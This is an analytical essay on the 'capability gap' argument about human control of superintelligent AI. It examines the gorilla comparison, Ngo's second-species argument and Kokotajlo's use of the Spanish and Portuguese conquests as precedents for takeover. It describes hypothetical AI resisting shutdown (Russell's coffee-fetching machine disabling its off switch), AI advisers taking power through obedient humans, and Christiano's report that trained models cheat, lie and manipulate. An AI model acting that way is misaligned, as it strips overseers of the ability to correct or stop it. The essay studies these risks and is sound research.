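# Whether a far more capable agent would defer to weaker ones: the capability gap in arguments about AI control

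## The argument from the capability gap

The argument from the capability gap concludes that humans should not expect to stay in charge of artificial intelligence that greatly surpasses them. Its first premise is a forecast that AI systems will one day be far better than humans at achieving almost any kind of goal. Its second is a generalisation that agents so much more able do not take orders from agents so much less able. The argument comes up most often in discussions of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

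Support for the generalisation comes mostly from comparisons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell speaks of a "gorilla problem", and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote of clever slaves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says there are few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

Set out as two premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. AI systems will far exceed humans in capability.
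2. Much less capable agents do not control much more capable ones.
3. So humans will not control such AI systems, unless the systems are disposed to let them.

The conclusion contains an exception that, strictly, the second premise also needs, since an agent with a settled disposition to take orders may take them from anybody. With that addition, the argument is milder than the slogan. Its conclusion is that where the gap is very large, control by the weaker side depends on what the stronger side wants. A person could accept this and remain an optimist, because much research on AI alignment (the effort to give AI systems the aims that people intend) is an attempt to make the exception true.

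The first premise is a forecast, to be judged by evidence about technology. The comparisons are meant to support the second premise, which can be read as a law without exceptions or as a tendency. If it is a law, a single clear counterexample would refute it. A tendency can survive counterexamples, but it makes the conclusion only probable, and how probable depends on how closely AI resembles the cases from which the tendency is drawn.

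### Capability, power and control

Capability is how well an agent can achieve goals across many tasks, given the same resources and permissions as others. If two cooks have identical kitchens and budgets, the more capable one makes better dinners across a wide range of dishes. The capability gap is the difference in capability between two agents. The condition of equal resources matters because if "capable" simply meant "able to get one's way", the second premise would be true by definition and no case could count for or against it.

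Power is the ability to change what happens in the world, and it depends on resources, position, allies and tools as well as capability. A mediocre cook who owns a restaurant has more power over the menu than the brilliant cook she employs. She controls him to the extent that she can steer his cooking toward her own ends and can correct or stop him. When he thinks a dish is wrong but makes it her way, he is deferring to her only if he could have quietly made it his own way.

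An employer depends on her cook if she needs his cooking and cannot easily find it elsewhere. She would no longer depend on him if ten good cooks applied for his job. He has leverage if he holds something that she wants and cannot take by force, such as a recipe he has never written down. Embodiment is having the physical means to sense and act, which need not involve one's own body. For example, a cook with a broken wrist can still run the kitchen by telling others what to chop.

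Nobody finds it odd when a less capable cook gives orders to a more capable one in a restaurant. The argument must therefore depend on the agent being much more capable than those it would defer to. The first premise predicts a much larger gap than the one between two cooks, and it is an open question whether arrangements that hold across small gaps also hold across large ones.

### Levels of control

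Control of an agent is also narrower than control of one's own affairs. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that even extensive discussions of losing control to AI often never define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it will happen anyway. Control in this sense need not be physical, and a schoolteacher or a political party can have it.

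Control also exists at different levels. A delivery company sets routes, deadlines and bonuses, and gets its parcels delivered while leaving the driving to the drivers. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing each sheep. Both control the result without controlling every detail, so humans do not necessarily lose control of an AI system as soon as they cannot follow or match its individual steps.

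Chin and colleagues list four conditions for such arrangements to work: the controller must be able to set and change goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, have a wide enough range of responses, and use parts whose goals fit its own. The condition about responses comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a regulator must be able to respond to the variety of disturbances its surroundings produce. A heating system would not meet these conditions if its heater were too weak for a blizzard, or if its thermostat read the temperature only once a year.

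Ashby's law is the nearest thing here to a mechanism behind the second premise, because a far more capable opponent could produce more kinds of trouble than the weaker side has answers for. But the law applies only to behavior that causes trouble. A delivery company needs no response to a driver who learns the guitar in the evenings. If the two sides' goals agree where they meet, the weaker side can get by with few responses, but it needs a great many where they conflict. Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off that makes agreement harder to secure as capability grows. Discretion helps drivers cope with closed roads and bad weather, but it also gives them more ways to depart from what the company wants.

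Their definition also implies that people can lose control of things they care about without any AI gaining it, for instance if fake evidence made with AI overwhelms the courts. The argument from the capability gap concerns only control of AI, which would not guarantee control of everything else.

### Whether the stronger agent must defer

The claim that a superintelligence would not have to obey people can mean that nobody could force it to, that it would have no self-interested reason to, or that it would have no moral duty to. These meanings are easy to confuse. A surgeon whose patient refuses an operation has to defer in all three senses, even though she knows far more medicine than the patient. If she tried to operate anyway, colleagues and the police could stop her. Even if nobody were there to stop her, she would have a reason to defer because she would lose her licence and her income.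 And she ought to defer because the body is the patient's, even if nobody would ever find out.

An agent that nobody can force may still have excellent reasons of self-interest to defer, and an agent with neither pressure nor incentive may still have a duty to do so. The second premise is a claim about what happens, so force and self-interest bear on it directly. Duty bears on it only through the agent's dispositions, because a machine's duty to defer is evidence that it will defer only if the machine cares about what it ought to do. It is also not obvious that the duty always favours control by the weaker party. The philosopher Nyholm, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, points out that self-control is usually good while control over others, as in slavery, is not.

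### Hume, Butler and Turing

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered what humans would owe a much weaker species. He imagined rational creatures living among people but so inferior in strength of body and mind that they could not resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that people would have no duties of justice toward them. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac takes the passage to imply that justice presupposes a rough equality of power. *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume would not even call relations with such creatures society, because society supposes a degree of equality and here one side would simply command.

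The creatures Hume describes might live well, but only for as long as their superiors chose to be kind. They are in this position because they are helpless, since he grants that they can reason. A species just as inferior in mind that could still hurt people, or withhold something they needed, would fall outside his example. His passage therefore supports a claim about agents who cannot act against their superiors, which is narrower than a claim about all less capable agents.

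The novelist Samuel Butler put humans on the weaker side. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press dated 13 June 1863 and signed Cellarius, he wrote that people were creating their own successors. He thought machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that humanity would in time stand to them as the horse and the dog stand to humanity. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build new ones, which made the interests of the two sides inseparable.

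Butler himself saw that the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce, and he noted that humans had every interest in helping them do so. His comparison with livestock is also less comforting than it sounds, since it rests on the claim that meat-eating has added more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is already impossible, then servitude has begun. This servitude doesn't require machines to want anything, because people tend them out of need. The dependence that was supposed to protect humans from machines now prevents humans from getting rid of them. The letter is plainly satirical, but both points about dependence are serious enough.

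The mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler's later novel *Erewhon* in a talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He said that once machines had begun to think, it would probably not take them long to outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage, therefore, one should expect them to take control. This conclusion depends on the second premise, for which Turing offered no further support. He did not treat loss of control as the only possible outcome of a gap in intelligence, however. In another broadcast that year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even then the species should feel greatly humbled.

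People disagree about how literally to take him. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* reads the remarks as gentle mockery with a serious edge, and the talk does make fun of intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. The inference could be sound even if he was joking, but he gave no argument for it, so his authority adds little.

### Where AI experts divide

People who study and build AI still disagree about Turing's switch. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them, about two thirds of whom were academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied.

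Their answers clustered into two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Of the whole sample, 35% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. By contrast, 51% expected drives toward self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

Those who hold the tool view can say that the second premise does not apply to AI, without rejecting the premise itself. A spreadsheet is better at sums than any accountant, but the question of whether it would defer to the accountant does not arise. The argument relies on an assumption that is usually left unstated, that the AI is an agent with goals that could conflict with human ones. To someone who doubts this assumption, comparisons with gorillas or conquerors are irrelevant, even if they are accurate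 about those cases.

Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that one can always turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read the research, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Field's own experiment provides little support for the first, since participants' opinions barely changed after they read one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology.

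The survey's percentages may not represent the field, because nine in ten of the people contacted did not reply. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The survey is better evidence about which beliefs are correlated than about how many experts hold them.

### What an analogy has to supply

An argument from analogy expects a new case to turn out like a known one because the two share certain features. Its strength depends on whether those features caused the known outcome. A diner who liked one restaurant has good reason to try another with the same chef, but little reason to try one because it has the same wallpaper. Differences between the cases also matter, since the same chef may disappoint on half the budget. A set of cases supports a generalisation only if nobody picked them for their outcome. Histories record conquests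 far more often than capable subordinates who followed orders for thirty years, so the examples that come readily to mind may overstate how often the stronger side takes over.

Four questions test whether a case bears on AI in the way the argument requires.

1. Did the capability gap produce the outcome? A side can win through numbers, wealth, position or luck, and then the case says little about capability even if the winner was also the more capable.
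2. Did the stronger side need the weaker? Butler's machines did, for as long as they could not build their own successors. Need gives the stronger side a reason to bargain, though it can also be a reason to capture and keep.
3. Could the weaker side act? Holding leverage is of no use to a party that notices the danger too late, cannot agree on a response or has no means of carrying one out. Hume's creatures could do nothing at all. Turing's switch helps only someone who can recognise the strategic moment and still reach the power supply.
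4. What did the stronger side want? An agent may be able to dominate another and have no interest in doing so, or may harm it while pursuing something else entirely. An employer can choose staff partly for what they want, and an AI developer can try to instil wants by training, whereas no wild animal ever had a say in what people would want from its habitat.

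## Humans and gorillas

The best-known comparison behind the second premise is between humans and gorillas. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but people decide where gorillas may live and whether anyone may shoot them, and gorillas have no such power over people. This is what we would expect if much less capable agents do not control much more capable ones. Whether AI would put humans in a similar position depends on how gorillas ended up in theirs.

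### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison at the start of *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, he wrote, but humans owe their dominant position to their cleverer brains. People now decide what happens to gorillas more than gorillas do, and if machine brains surpassed human ones, machines would likewise decide what happens to people. Bostrom attributes this control to general intelligence, but his comparison leaves open what the more intelligent side will do with it. A commentary at WUNC (2014), an American public radio station, noted that gorillas depend on human goodwill to survive, while illegal hunters and conservationists work against each other.

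Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, named this worry the gorilla problem, which he defines as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes substantially more intelligent machines. He answers the question without relying on gorillas, by arguing that people cannot state their aims completely and that a machine pursuing an incomplete version of those aims will have reason to resist interference. For example, a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is turned off. Russell expects the machine to get its way if its goal conflicts with a person's, and he uses the argument about incomplete aims to explain why such a conflict would arise.

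The AI researcher Richard Ngo turned the comparison into a longer argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as a person. Humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and Ngo expects AIs to become better than humans at both. If the AIs do not want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, so he calls this the second species argument. Unlike Bostrom's sentence about gorillas, it also assumes that the AIs will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals, and that by default those goals will not be what people want. Someone who holds the tool view of AI can reject the argument by denying the first of these assumptions.

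The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He admits that this is "very far from airtight logic", though he likes the advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. His premise is about power, whereas Bostrom's is about intelligence, so the gorilla comparison has to connect the two. Brock (2026) argues in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that it does not. He thinks the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without showing how a machine's accomplishments would become power over people who oppose it.

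### How gorillas fare under human power

There are four subspecies of gorilla, and their numbers have moved in different directions.

| Subspecies | Estimated number | Date | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland | about 362,000 | 2013 | falling by 2.7% a year |
| Grauer's (eastern lowland) | about 6,800 | 2021 | down from about 16,900 in the mid-1990s |
| Mountain | 1,063 | 2015 to 2018 | rising |
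| Cross River | fewer than 300 | 2010s | uncertain |

The western lowland estimate comes from *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees in Western Equatorial Africa* (Strindberg et al., 2018). The main influences named in the title are poaching, disease (chiefly Ebola) and the forest that apes need. About 80% of the apes in the region lived outside protected areas. Grauer's gorillas live in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups and miners have moved into their forests. The Wildlife Conservation Society estimated their number at only 3,800 in 2016, and the higher 2021 figure reflects better surveys more than a recovery.

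The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to 604 in a 2015–2016 survey. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins et al., 2011) compares groups under two levels of protection. Some groups were used to people, and had guards who followed them every day and vets who treated their injuries. These groups grew by about 4% a year, while groups with ordinary protection shrank by about 0.7% a year. Protection was not assigned at random, so other differences may have contributed. Still, all the gorillas were of the same subspecies and lived in the same mountains, and it is hard to think of anything they did themselves that would explain the gap.

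Russell's remark that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow" fits this evidence well, apart from the deaths caused by Ebola, which people did not choose. The decline also required little hostility: hunters want meat, miners want ore, and loggers want timber. So the absence of a drive to dominate in AI systems, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun finds reassuring, would not be enough to protect people if the systems wanted something else and people were in the way.

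Gorillas also have no leverage. Rwanda charges foreign tourists $1,500 for a permit to spend an hour with them, which gives the government a good reason to keep them alive. But the gorillas cannot withhold the visits or raise the price, so their value to people protects them without giving them any say in how people treat them.

Gorillas could not have acted in time either. In an interview that NDTV published in September 2026 as *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell said that chimpanzees cannot understand how humans might make them extinct, because they cannot comprehend things like nuclear weapons. Humans can at least discuss the danger beforehand, but Russell's point is that they may still fail to foresee the form it takes. A chess novice can be certain that she will lose to a grandmaster without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate,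 and her certainty doesn't help her defend.

### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

Gorillas therefore pass most of the tests for helplessness, but it is less clear that intelligence made them helpless. One objection is that intelligence is too vague a concept to explain anything. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees would be no better off. This answers Kelly, because an overall gap can be large even if the weaker side does better on some measures, but it does not identify which human abilities made gorillas helpless.

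In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children were old enough to handle the tasks but had not yet been to school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze, reading a pointing gesture or learning a solution by watching.

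On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees succeeded on about 68% of trials, and the orangutans on 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored 74%, compared with 36% for the chimpanzees and 33% for the orangutans. In one task, an experimenter showed each subject how to pop open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children copied the method, while the apes tended to smash the tube or pull at the contents with their teeth. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young humans are particularly good at learning from others, rather than simply more intelligent than apes in general.

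David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins object in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* (2019) that such comparisons confuse species with upbringing. The children had grown up in human families and were tested by their own species, while the apes lived in sanctuaries and were tested by humans. These differences could exaggerate the social gap, but they matter less for the physical scores, where the apes did well despite them. The experiment also provides little evidence about adults, who are much better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning. But adults have spent many years learning from other people, so the adult gap cannot show what a human brain would manage without that learning.

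The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks a human brain would manage badly without knowledge inherited from others. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans dominate the planet because they accumulate know-how over generations, most of which no individual could work out alone. He describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then began to prepare nardoo themselves without knowing the steps that make it safe to live on, and they grew weaker although they had plenty to eat. Both died, but their companion John King lived with the Yandruwandha and survived. The explorers had the same kind of brain as their hosts but lacked their inherited knowledge.

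Henrich also argues that larger and better-connected populations keep more of their know-how, because learners have more skilled people to copy. He points to Tasmania, where people appear to have made fewer kinds of tools after rising seas cut the island off from the mainland. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen et al., 2016) disputes this use of the archaeological record. Henrich's main claim, that people rely on know-how accumulated by others, does not depend on Tasmania, though, since hardly anyone alive could make a pencil from raw materials.

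Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the same idea against arguments for AI x-risk (existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across an ocean. Much of Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly the intelligence of people who lived between Alice's time and his. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with strangers. An AI could therefore be more intelligent than one human and still be far from surpassing humanity. If it were only somewhat cleverer than Bob, it might be no more dangerous than a person who was equally clever.

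Grace's point weakens any argument that moves straight from "smarter than a person" to "able to overpower people", but it does not refute the gorilla comparison. Bostrom himself wrote that a modest advantage in general intelligence had compounded as each generation built on the last, so he and Henrich disagree less than it may seem. Gorillas have also lived near people with tools, farms and eventually libraries without adopting any of them. Given the same access to human knowledge as a child, a gorilla would still be much less capable. Culture explains human power, but the capacity to take part in culture is a feature of the mind, so the important question for AI is whether it has that capacity too.

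### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They prefer to speak of capability and power rather than "intelligence". They point out that modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the climate because of their tools and knowledge. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology.

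An AI could take control from people in two steps. Its capabilities may give it power, and it may then use that power to take control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but they think people can interrupt the first step. An operator can restrict a system to the files and tools its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. Similarly, a brilliant bookkeeper who can see the accounts is less of a risk without the authority to sign cheques. Narayanan and Kapoor say that those who worry about superintelligence have given up on interrupting this step, and so rely entirely on giving a powerful system the right aims.

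The distinction is a good answer to anyone who thinks power comes automatically with intelligence. It is a weaker answer to the second premise, which does not require that power come from intelligence alone. People with guns and bulldozers dominate gorillas, whether that power is attributed to their intelligence or to their tools. If AI systems acquired better tools than people have, it would not help much to point out that their power came from the tools. The distinction therefore matters most while people can still decide which tools an AI gets.

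Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that the gap will be large. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help, and they expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real tasks. Chess is one of these, and they concede that a human teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They regard chess as unusual because it rewards high-speed calculation, which most work does not.

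Their comparison assumes that the AI in the team is on the human's side. A person with a cooperative AI adviser may well be a match for a hostile AI of the same quality. But if she cannot check the advice, she is relying on the adviser's disposition to help, and the argument from the capability gap already made an exception for machines with that disposition. Her team is a counterexample to the second premise only if she can control the adviser in some other way, such as by having several AI systems check one another.

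### Two predictions about the size of the gap

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought that chance limits how well anyone can do at either task, and that humans are already close to that limit.

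In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Professional canvassers are about as trained as human persuaders get, so a nearly threefold difference is hard to reconcile with the view that they were already near the limit of persuasion.

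This makes the reason they gave for their prediction much less plausible, but it does not quite refute the prediction as they worded it. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted an earlier experiment, in which subjects could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. They could make the same reply here. Someone who gives to charity after a good conversation with an AI may be glad she did, and nobody has shown that the same AI could persuade her to hand over her house keys.

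Humans were still ahead at forecasting in the last comparison that can be cited with confidence, though it is a year old. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) had an error score of 0.081 on its test, ForecastBench, compared with 0.101 for the best language model, where lower is better. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around late 2026. Parity would still be consistent with the prediction that AI will not pull clearly ahead of trained people. Many ForecastBench questions are not about geopolitics, so a model's win there would be only indirect evidence about elections.

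The dispute about limits extends well beyond these two skills. In *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that once people find a way to automate a task, computers usually perform it far better and faster than humans. They cite Go, where AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Narayanan and Kapoor think games are misleading evidence, since a program can play itself millions of times at no risk, while a self-driving car has to learn on roads with pedestrians. That is a fair objection to the Go example, but it is less convincing against protein structure prediction, which Bensinger and colleagues also cite, and, after the 2026 results, against persuasion.

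### Copying, shared knowledge and tools

If culture gave humans their power, AI systems may be able to have it too. They learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge humanity has accumulated. Grace's Stone Age genius had none of that knowledge. A modern AI is much closer to Bob, though it has read far more than he has. Accumulated knowledge still helps only those who can learn from it, and a gorilla could not have used a manual on nardoo that might have helped Burke and Wills.

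AI systems can also spread what they learn in ways that people cannot. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, and her students absorb only part of what she knows. An organisation with one trained AI can run many copies of it, limited mainly by the supply of computers. The copies can exchange notes, and developers can train a later model on the copies' best work. AI systems can also use software, search for information and run experiments with the same tools as people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano says in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI agents could soon number in the billions, outdo the most skilled people at nearly any task and think far more quickly (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

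Grace's example of Alice and Bob shows that a lone mind is weak, but a strong reply is that an AI need not be alone. If groups are what matter, the relevant comparison is between groups of people and groups of AI systems, and the AI groups may be larger and share discoveries faster.

Copies of a single model, however, lack the variety of a human society. In Henrich's account, human populations are strong partly because different people try different things and the useful accidents spread. A thousand identical copies may all overlook the same mistake. Developers can reduce the problem by training different models, though models that learned from similar text may still share blind spots.

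Grace also notes that taking part in society depends on trust. Bob can order his drinks because a bank honours his card, and people might refuse to trust an AI agent in a similar way. But companies have strong commercial reasons to trust one, since an agent without access to email, money or code cannot do much work for them. For now, AI systems also depend on people to build and maintain their hardware, and humans never depended on gorillas in this way.

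### Gorillas did not design humans

The largest difference between the cases is that gorillas did not design, train or choose to deploy humans. Russell remarks that the ancestors of gorillas created the human lineage by accident, around ten million years ago. They had no chance to test an early human, reject it or decide what it should care about. Bostrom acknowledged this difference from the beginning, since the Oxford Martin School's description of his book adds that humans "get to make the first move". Russell compares the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of an alien civilisation, but points out that people have some say over AI.

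This difference affects what the stronger side wants, which was left to luck in the gorilla case. Suppose gorillas had bred humans for a thousand generations and kept only those who brought them fruit. Modern humans might then love bringing fruit to gorillas, and their greater intelligence would make them very good at it. Optimists about AI alignment hope for a similar outcome, and nothing in the actual history of gorillas is evidence against it.

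But the breeding might also have produced humans who brought fruit only while a gorilla was watching. Selection acts on behaviour the selector can observe, and a much less capable selector notices less. Christiano thinks AI training already has this problem. He says current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he does not think the available fixes are dependable yet. If he is right, humans have an advantage over gorillas but do not yet know how to use it reliably.

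The advantage of moving first also belongs to particular people. Humans, unlike gorillas, can agree to prevent a more capable agent from emerging, but they may not do so. A careful developer can delay a system until it passes its tests, while a rival releases a similar one. Russell told NDTV that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety before release, as aircraft makers must before anyone boards. Such a requirement would make the first move closer to a collective decision.

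Designing the more capable agent can also weaken people's position. People build AI systems to be useful, so they give them access to machines, accounts and private information from the start. Humans had to take the forest from the gorillas gradually, without the gorillas' help.

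## Small Spanish and Portuguese forces against large states

The gap between humans and gorillas is too wide to show how small a gap would let one side dominate the other. The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century bear on that question, because both sides were human and the invaders' advantages were modest by comparison. A few hundred Spaniards set out against the largest state in Mexico and defeated it in about two years, and an even smaller party captured the ruler of the Inca empire.

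### Whether a conqueror needs more power than everyone else

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses these conquests in an argument about AI. He responds to the view that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. On that view, a conqueror must either start out like China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Kokotajlo had heard versions of this view from Grace and Christiano, among others. An AI in a single laboratory begins with very little money and no territory, so it would seem to need technology far beyond anyone's defences.

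His counterexamples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Each had a tiny fraction of the resources of the states he attacked, had a lot to learn about them on arrival, and spent part of his campaign fighting or scheming against his own countrymen. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and their soldiers mostly fought with swords.

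In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo explains how such a small force could win. A conqueror has to get people to obey him, which takes persuasion as well as fighting. People will often obey whoever they expect others to obey, so an early victory attracts followers who help win the next battle. Rivals may change sides after a defeat, or without a fight. The number of soldiers each side has at the start is therefore a poor guide to who will win.

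The same process would let an AI without a body act through people. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who do not. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, with obedient humans to suppress the rest.

He concludes only that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think, and he grants that three historical cases prove nothing about AI. But one good counterexample refutes a claim about what every conqueror must have. A weaker form of the view he attacks does survive, because Cortés had a very large army by the time he won, even though he didn't need one at the start.

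### The conquest of Mexico

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook account. Kokotajlo puts the force at about 500 men and 13 horses. His target was the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. The Aztecs took tribute from many city-states that resented paying it, and they had never subdued the neighbouring state of Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards and then allied with them.

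In November 1519 the emperor Moctezuma received Cortés in the capital as a guest. Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and gave orders through him for several months, so the Spaniards had some control over a huge state before they defeated its army.

The Spaniards nearly lost everything the next year. Cortés had sailed without permission, and the governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of his own to arrest him. Cortés left some 200 men in the capital, marched to the coast, surprised the newcomers and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his men in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés got back into the city, but the Aztecs trapped him in the palace. Moctezuma died there, and Spanish and Aztec accounts disagree about who killed him. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards and their allies fought their way out along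 a causeway. Cortés admitted to losing 150 Spaniards and more than 2,000 allies. Bernal Díaz, one of his soldiers, put the Spanish dead at over 860 for the retreat and the days that followed.

The Tlaxcalans took in the survivors, although they could probably have killed them. That autumn smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, most likely from the force that had come to arrest Cortés. The disease was new to Mexico, so the local people had no immunity, whereas many Spaniards had survived it as children. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, and an often-quoted one is 40% of the Aztecs. Moctezuma's successor died after less than three months as emperor, and several leading Tlaxcalans died too.

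Cortés began the siege in May 1521. His men had built 13 small warships, which they used to control the lake and keep food from reaching the island. Kokotajlo, using figures from Wikipedia, gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. These ranges are too wide to say which side was larger. Even with the lowest estimate of allies, Spaniards made up little more than 1% of Cortés's army. The city fell in August. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and claimed the whole region.

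### Peru and the Indian Ocean ports

Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards, had killed the emperor, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to a meeting and came with a largely unarmed retinue. Pizarro's men ambushed the retinue and seized him. For months they gave orders through him, then killed him and ruled through other members of the Inca elite. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards did not take the last Inca stronghold until 1572.

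Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He had better ships than his opponents, though in several battles they had more cannon. He wanted to control Indian Ocean trade by holding the main ports, without trying to conquer the empires behind them. He took Goa in India, Malacca on the Malay Peninsula and Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. His attack on Aden, which guarded the way into the Red Sea, failed in 1513, so Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that he had completed his plan by that year.

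### How much of the work disease did

Several readers objected that smallpox caused what Kokotajlo had attributed to technology and cunning. If they are right, the conquests are weak evidence about capability, because immunity to a disease doesn't depend on how well people plan, fight or negotiate.

Kokotajlo answers that no plague helped Afonso. Afonso's victories are therefore good evidence that a small force could take ports without a plague, but much weaker evidence about empires, since he never conquered one.

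He also notes that Cortés had captured the emperor and found allies before smallpox reached Mexico, and that the epidemic then killed people on both sides. But the Aztecs had also driven Cortés out of their capital before the epidemic. When he came back, he had a far larger allied army and smallpox had weakened the city, so comparing the two attempts cannot show which change made the difference.

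Kokotajlo argued that even if disease had killed 90% of the Aztecs and Incas, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times. One critic replied that a state that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its strength, because commanders die, fields go untended and nobody knows whom to obey.

The critic is right about that, but fewer people had died by the time of the main fighting, perhaps half the population or less. The Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans, and no band of a few hundred strangers took over a European kingdom as a result. So disease probably made the conquests much easier but wasn't enough by itself. Kokotajlo once added the caveat that such takeovers happen "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories. He may have withdrawn it too quickly, because in Peru, at least, Pizarro arrived at the end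 of a civil war that an epidemic had helped to start.

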